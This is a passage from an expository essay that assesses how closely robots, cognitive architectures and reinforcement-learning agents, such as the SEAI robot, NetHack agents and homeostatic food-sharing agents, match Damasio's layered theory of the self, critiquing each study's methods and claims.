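This shows that the robot can treat people differently according to how they behaved before, which neither of the simpler versions could do. But Cominelli and colleagues had programmed its preference for friendly people by giving the rules about positively marked people a higher priority than those about negatively marked ones. The robot learned from experience only which group each visitor belonged to. A table of names and scores could have redirected its gaze in the same way without any emotion, so the experiment doesn't show that the emotional machinery was necessary.

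Once a person has a marker, that person no longer affects the robot's mood, so the rude visitor probably couldn't have earned a better marker by coming back to apologise. The robot might also give a marker to the wrong person, much as the music was credited with the draught's effect. The robot's mood fades slowly, and a marker goes to whoever has its attention when the mood crosses the threshold, so an innocent visitor who arrived just after a rude one could get the rude visitor's marker.

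### How well SEAI fits Damasio's theory

SEAI has all the parts of the music example, but Cominelli and colleagues assign them to different layers.

| Step in the music example | Bosse and colleagues | Cominelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Music causes a bodily response | Emotion | Protoself |
| The brain represents the changed body | Feeling, still unconscious | Core consciousness |
| s0, s1 and s2 connect the change to the music | Core consciousness | Extended consciousness |

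Bosse and colleagues are closer to Damasio, whose core consciousness needs the second-order map that s2 represents. Cominelli and colleagues describe core consciousness the same way when they summarise the theory, but they credit the robot with it a step earlier. They concede that at this stage the robot has no clear link between a stimulus, the robot's bodily state and its feeling, although the core self is supposed to provide that link.

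Their protoself has a similar problem. They say that SEAI meets the definition because its fact list contains facts about the surroundings and the bodily state that those surroundings produced. Damasio's protoself maps only the body. A fact about who is in the room belongs to the robot's map of objects, and putting it in the protoself removes the distinction between body and object, which the core self has to connect.

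In the sequence that Cominelli and colleagues describe, even the robot's bodily state has little to do with its physical body. The program records a new body preparation as a change in the robot's body before it sends any command to the face. It then reads back its own numbers, so the robot "senses" a frown that it hasn't made yet. They call this the body loop, but it is closer to Damasio's as-if loop.

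Of the three labels, "extended consciousness" overstates the robot's abilities the most. A marker lets the robot's past affect its present, and Cominelli and colleagues describe the collection of markers as an autobiographical emotional memory. But a marker doesn't record what the visitor did, when he did it or what else happened that day. Damasio's autobiographical self also includes the anticipated future, and storing a score is far from expecting something to happen.

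Cominelli and colleagues acknowledge SEAI's largest omission, writing that "homeostasis control is missing" and that the robot's physiological parameters are only symbolic. SEAI does measure the robot's power use once a second and includes the result in its description of the body. This is its closest equivalent to interoception, but the robot doesn't use the measurement to keep anything within safe limits.

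SEAI's designers count it as an advantage that engineers could transfer FACE's "personality", along with its memories and beliefs, to a different robot by adapting the software for the new sensors and motors. A functionalist would not object, but in Damasio's theory a self begins with a map of one particular body, and memories matter because of how they affect that map. SEAI's personality is portable largely because so little of it is about FACE's body. A marker in SEAI, for instance, holds an identity number, a score and a pair of emotion values, all of which would mean the same thing in any robot.

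### Other projects that cite the layers

The developers of LIDA, a software model of the mind, also considered using Damasio's layers. LIDA follows global workspace theory, in which pieces of information compete for attention and the winner becomes conscious. In *Impressions and Links from AISB 2011*, Laub (2011) reports a talk in which Uma Ramamurthy discussed adding a protoself, a minimal core self and an extended self to LIDA. She suggested that LIDA might already have a protoself, since that layer is a short-term record of the organism's current state, so the work would concentrate on the other two.

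Ramamurthy, Franklin and Agrawal (2012), in *Self-system in a model of cognition*, also discuss the problems of giving a software agent or robot a self. They treat the protoself as the part that might need no work, although any program that monitors itself has a short-term record of its current state. The group later took up a different theory. Ryan, Agrawal and Franklin (2020), in *The pattern theory of self in artificial general intelligence*, start from Shaun Gallagher's proposal that a self is a pattern of many aspects, and offer a conceptual plan for building one in LIDA. LIDA is therefore better evidence of how engineers have read Damasio than of what happens when someone builds his layers.

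Robots have bodies, so they should come closer to Damasio's model than software does. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (*Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics*, 2024) compare his core self with what they call the minimal self, a sense of owning one's body and causing one's actions. They report that engineers have studied robots' sense of posture and movement extensively. Some robots also learn a simplified map of how their bodies can move and sense, which Prescott and colleagues connect with Damasio's idea of a sensory portal. So robotics has made progress on two of the protoself's three groups of maps, those of the body's frame and its sensory portals.

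Interoception, the remaining group, is the part of the protoself that Damasio ties most closely to survival, and engineers have made the least progress on it. It is "largely lacking" in robotics research. Prescott and colleagues explain that robots don't breathe, digest or excrete, so they have much less going on inside them to sense. Few robots are covered in artificial skin, which mostly detects touch or shape without registering whether the contact is good or bad for the robot. Prescott and colleagues expect self-healing materials and robots that gather their own energy to help.

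### What the 2010 revision would change

This gap was less damaging under the 1999 theory. If consciousness begins only with the second-order map, a programmer can leave the lower layers crude and concentrate on that map, as Bosse and colleagues did with s2. SEAI came out eight years after *Self Comes to Mind* but does not cite the book, and repeats the description of feelings as "still unconscious".

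The primordial feelings of the 2010 book come earlier than that, and Damasio has since made stronger claims about feelings. Closer To Truth quotes him on the "intrinsic conscious nature of feelings", and Damasio and Damasio, in *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, argue that consciousness is impossible without them. On this view, the woman is conscious before the music starts, so s2 marks only the point at which she knows that the music has affected her, not the beginning of her consciousness.

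The change would affect even the start of the model. Bosse and colleagues use s0 for the protoself before the music, but define it by the absence of any representation of music or shivers. Under the 2010 theory, the woman's brain would already be mapping her heartbeat, temperature and posture then, and she would feel well or unwell to some degree. To represent this, the model would need constantly changing bodily conditions, limits within which her body has to keep them, and a measure of how well her body is doing.

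SEAI also starts from a blank state. When three people stand in front of the robot and do nothing, its emotion module settles at zero valence and zero arousal. The robot's one background mood is the sadness it shows when nobody is there, but this comes from an empty camera view, not the state of its body. A designer could instead link the mood to the robot's power supply, so that it felt "worse" as its battery ran down. That would be closer to the 2010 theory, but the robot would have about as much of a protoself as a robot vacuum that looks for its charger when its battery is low.

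## Has a trained agent developed anything like a core self?

SEAI's designers wrote its rules by hand, so the robot has only the layers they gave it, but a system that learns might develop parts of a self that nobody programmed. In *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020), Krauss and Maier argue that Damasio's account of core consciousness is mechanistic enough to implement as a computer program, and that machine learning could supply the details that nobody knows how to code. They think other researchers have neglected the theory because Damasio first published it in a popular book.

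### Feeling as a training loss

Krauss and Maier sketch eight network designs, from a simple classifier to a system with memory and language. Partway through the series, they add "emotion", an extra input that is positive when the system is in a good state and negative when it is in a bad one. They pair it with a target value, so that a system with a full battery gains nothing by charging it further. They also add a world model, which predicts what the system will perceive next. They don't expect either addition to produce consciousness while the system's own state and its world model remain unconnected.

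The design Krauss and Maier attribute to Damasio connects the two and adds a "feeling", which they express as a training loss. A loss is a number that measures how badly a network does at a task, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Here the task is to recover an image of the self from the world model. They say such a loss expresses a desire to exist in the world, and they sum up the theory as "Sentio ergo sum" (I feel, therefore I am).

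This is a poor match for a feeling. A navigation app can locate itself on a map without having any desire to exist. A loss is also used only during training, so a finished network could keep running with no "feeling" at all.

Krauss and Maier also change the core self, making core consciousness depend largely on recognising oneself in one's own picture of the world. Damasio's core self connects an object with a change in the body, so the woman with the hot cup doesn't need to know where in the kitchen she is standing. Their protoself also differs from his, because they describe it as an automaton that reacts to stimuli and say little about maps of the body. They admit that a machine built to any of their designs might only imitate consciousness. Their emphasis on self-location shaped the experiment that followed.

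### An agent in a NetHack room

Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, including Krauss and Maier, tested whether an agent develops a world model and a self-model while learning to play a game (*Probing for consciousness in machines*, 2025). They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. The agents played in rooms from NetHack, a dungeon game that represents everything with simple symbols.

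Each room was a grid of 15 by 15 squares. An agent started on a random square and had to find a staircase on another. It earned +1 for reaching the staircase, lost 0.001 for every step, and had at most 300 steps. One version of the room was empty, one had three monsters, and one had 15 hidden traps that teleported the agent to a random square. The hardest version had both monsters and traps and was dark, so the agent could see only the squares next to it. Each agent trained in a single version.

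The researchers then let the trained agents play and recorded their internal activity along with their true positions. They trained probes on 200,000 of these samples to predict the agent's row and column from the activity alone, then tested them on another 30,000.

In the first experiment, the agents had no memory but saw the whole map and a close-up of the 9 by 9 squares around them. Later agents had a memory component and saw only the 5 by 5 or 3 by 3 squares around them. For these agents, Immertreu and colleagues left out positions near the walls so that a probe couldn't succeed just because a wall was in view. This also reduced the number of possible rows and columns, so they give a different chance level for each experiment.

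| Agent | Empty room | Monsters | Traps | Both, in the dark | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map, no memory | not tested | not tested | 8.0–8.8% | 25.2–35.1% | 6.7% |
| 5 by 5 view, memory | 25.6–37.4% | 58.5–67.4% | 40.6–47.3% | 25.1–30.4% | 9.1% |
| 3 by 3 view, memory | 54.8–59.7% | 49.5–54.7% | 34.0–36.3% | 27.6–30.4% | 7.7% |

The ranges cover probes of different parts of the network and, for the agents with memory, both simple and more complex probes. The scores count rows and columns separately, so they overstate how well the probes located the agent. If row and column errors were independent, even the best probe, at 67%, would identify the exact square about 45% of the time. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

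### What the probes found

The results for the agents with memory are good evidence of a simple world model. When no wall is in view, patches of floor look much alike, so the information about position must have come from what the agent had seen and done earlier. It could have passed a wall and kept track of its steps since then. Teleportation disrupts any such count, yet the probes still did far better than chance in the rooms with traps.

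The results without memory are much weaker. The map the agent received included its own symbol, so a probe might have read the position from the input, as the researchers acknowledge. In the room with traps, the probes' accuracy was only 8.0–8.8%, close to the 6.7% chance level. That chance level assumes that the agent visits every row equally often. An agent walking between random squares spends more time near the middle, so a probe that always guessed a middle row would probably beat 6.7%.

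The differences between rooms are hard to interpret. In the empty room, the probes did much better on the agent with the smaller view, but in rooms with monsters or traps they did worse on it. Immertreu and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs but retrained only the probe each time, so another agent trained in the same room might have given quite different numbers. They also don't report a comparison with an untrained network, whose memory would also hold some traces of recent views. They suggest testing all the agents in the same room, which would make the comparison fairer.

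A protoself would have to map the agent's condition, not just its location. In NetHack, an obvious measure of condition is hit points, which track a character's health and appear in a status line at the bottom of the screen. The standard network for these rooms processes that line, but Immertreu and colleagues removed the part that does so. An agent could therefore lose health to a monster without receiving any direct signal of the loss. Since the network received no bodily variable and the researchers didn't probe for one, the experiment didn't test for a protoself, and so it couldn't have found a core self either.

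In their abstract, Immertreu and colleagues still conclude that the agent can form "rudimentary world and self models". They locate the self-model in the activity of the agent's memory component, which they say represents the history of its internal states. But the probes read the agent's position from this same activity, and it isn't a model of the agent's body just because it is inside the network.

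The agent's own symbol is a better candidate for a protoself, because it always stays at the centre of the agent's view while everything around it changes. Damasio also bases the self on what is relatively stable. But a protoself has to change when the body does, and this symbol never changes, so it can't show that anything has happened to the agent.

Immertreu and colleagues treat reward as a simple stand-in for feeling. They concede that a single number can't capture the variety of an animal's feelings, and that their agents have no stake in the outcome. Another problem is that the agents never perceive the reward. It changes the network during training, and the researchers recorded the network's activity after training had finished. The network's closest equivalent to a sense that things are going well or badly is probably an output that estimates how much reward lies ahead. But this output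 tracks the agent's progress towards a staircase, not the state of its body.

The experiment also left out the loss that Krauss and Maier thought essential. The probes did something similar by recovering the agent's position, but the researchers trained them after the agents had been trained, and training the probes did not change the agents.

### Would the agent miss its map?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Immertreu and colleagues therefore propose to alter the activity that encodes an agent's position and see whether the agent then behaves as though it were somewhere else. They cite Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), who used this kind of method on a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

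They also want to give agents hit points or experience levels as inputs and to reward changes in them. This proposal matters more for Damasio's theory. A network could use its map of the room perfectly and still have no protoself, but an agent whose health affected its inputs and rewards would at least have something for a protoself to map.

Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, judge that the experiment found "structural precursors" to Damasio's theory, but not a full self-model or the three layers emerging one from another. They think it went further than two comparable tests of other theories because it looked for representations of the self and the world. That assessment is generous, since the experiment's probes looked only for the agent's location.

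They would consider an agent a stronger candidate for having a core self if it kept learning and had lasting internal variables that it needed to keep within limits. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent usually gets its goals from a designer, and much of its learning stops when training ends.

### Digits that change the learner

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, had already trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while regulating its own learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it.

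At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the program chose whether to "ingest" the current digit or reject it. It simulated the network learning from recent examples at its current rate and at the rate the digit would produce. If the new rate gave better accuracy, the program adopted it. Man and colleagues compare this to someone who has to tell coffee from beer while also using them to manage their alertness.

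The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that an image of a zero might now count as a "nine". Each swap also reversed the effects of the two images on the learning rate. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate drifted at random.

When the labels stayed the same, the network with the constant rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 label swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 digits, the accuracy of the network with the constant rate fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating one continued to improve. Man and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures of clothing.

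The experiment shows that Man and colleagues' design adapts well, but not that vulnerability is the reason. A network with an adjustable learning rate should cope better with changing rules whether or not it "needs" anything. The random network shows that aimless changes to the rate don't help, but Man and colleagues didn't compare their design with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each learning step automatically. They acknowledge this, and that both sets of images were simple.

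It's also unclear how vulnerable the network was. Man and colleagues argue that mistakes are dangerous for it because a network that misreads a digit will also misjudge the digit's effect. In their printed pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the label the network predicts, not the true one, so a 3 mistaken for an 8 affects the network exactly as an 8 would. In this version, misreading a digit can't make the network misjudge its effect. The misreading only determines whether the program tries a slightly higher or slightly lower rate.

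The network also did not behave much like a self-regulating body, which normally returns to its usual temperature after a fever. When the researchers alternated calm periods with periods of rapid swapping, the network raised its learning rate during the swapping but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in later calm periods.

The network's only input is the image. The surrounding program stores the learning rate and compares the simulations, so the network has no representation of what is being regulated. A protoself needs both a map and something to regulate. The NetHack agents were almost the opposite case, because they had a map but nothing to regulate.

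### Agents that run out of energy

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, come closer. Their agents receive their own energy level as an input, have a memory component like the one in the NetHack agents, and earn rewards by regulating that energy. The reward for each step is

r = β(D_before − D_after)

where D, the "drive", measures how far the agent's energy is from its ideal level, and β is a scaling constant. In one of their simulations, the ideal level is 0, D is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. Food adds 0.1 to the energy level, and each step uses 0.003. An agent at −0.5 therefore earns about 9 points by eating, while an agent at +0.5 loses about 11. In NetHack the staircase is always worth the same, but here the value of food depends on the state of the agent's body. This is much closer to what Damasio means by biological value.

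In another simulation, two agents roam a field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and if either agent falls below −1, the run ends. An agent that neglects its energy loses the ability to restore it, which is a real form of vulnerability. But a new run begins after each one ends, so the agents aren't mortal as Christov-Moore and colleagues define it.

Yoshida and Man studied when such agents would share food. In their simplest setup, one agent had food and its partner could get none without help. Letting the first agent see its partner's energy level made almost no difference. The first agent shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat this as the most direct support for their view of how care develops. But the result is unsurprising given the reward, since Yoshida and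 Man's analysis shows that an agent regulating only its own energy always does best by eating the food itself.

Another experiment is more relevant to the self. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed formula calculated from its energy level. One agent trained a decoder to estimate its own energy from its own expressions, then used it to estimate its partner's energy. In a simple corridor, pairs survived for an average of about 2,100 to 2,800 steps when the decoder was trained and the partner's drive counted towards the agent's own. When the partner's drive counted but the decoder was untrained, they survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. When the partner's drive didn't count, they survived for about 300 to 370 steps, whether or not the decoder was trained.

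The decoder is a small self-model that the agent learned from its own states. But Yoshida and Man chose what it should learn and supplied the correct answers, since the agent already received its energy level as an input. The decoder also lacks information about why the energy changed, which Damasio's core self would need. An agent can learn to eat when its energy is low without representing that the food restored it.

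Yoshida and Man measured the agents' behaviour but didn't probe their internal activity. A probe for energy wouldn't reveal much, because energy is one of the inputs. A better probe would test whether the activity reflects what caused an energy loss. In the roaming simulation, agents lose energy gradually over time, but rare accidents drop it to −0.7 at once. Researchers could arrange for an accident and ordinary use to cause the same loss, and then test whether the agent's activity distinguished them. If it did, the agent would be able to tell apart two causes of the same change, which Bosse and colleagues' listener failed to do when she attributed shivers from a draught to the music.

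Dror and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which an agent can damage itself, suffer damage from its surroundings and make repairs. They would look for signs that the agent found the effects of its own actions less surprising and responded more strongly to damage from outside. They would then give it a tool and see whether it began to treat the tool as part of its body. They say that finding none of these behaviours would count against their theory.

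Other researchers are working on more complicated needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system in which separate sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action, similar to how needs compete in Solms and colleagues' agent. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using an agent's estimates of its internal state both as a reward and to control how it learns, but the work is conceptual and does not include a working agent.

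Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, including Damasio, want to extend the idea to language models that also process images (*Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, 2025). They report that existing tests of embodiment in these models cover only interactions with the outside world, and that nobody had yet given such a model internal embodiment in the biological sense. They suggest adding simulated bodily variables and testing how well the models regulate them.

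They also hope that safer behaviour could come from "shared sensitivity to homeostatic variables". Yoshida and Man's results suggest that this sensitivity wouldn't be enough unless the other's need also counted as the model's own.
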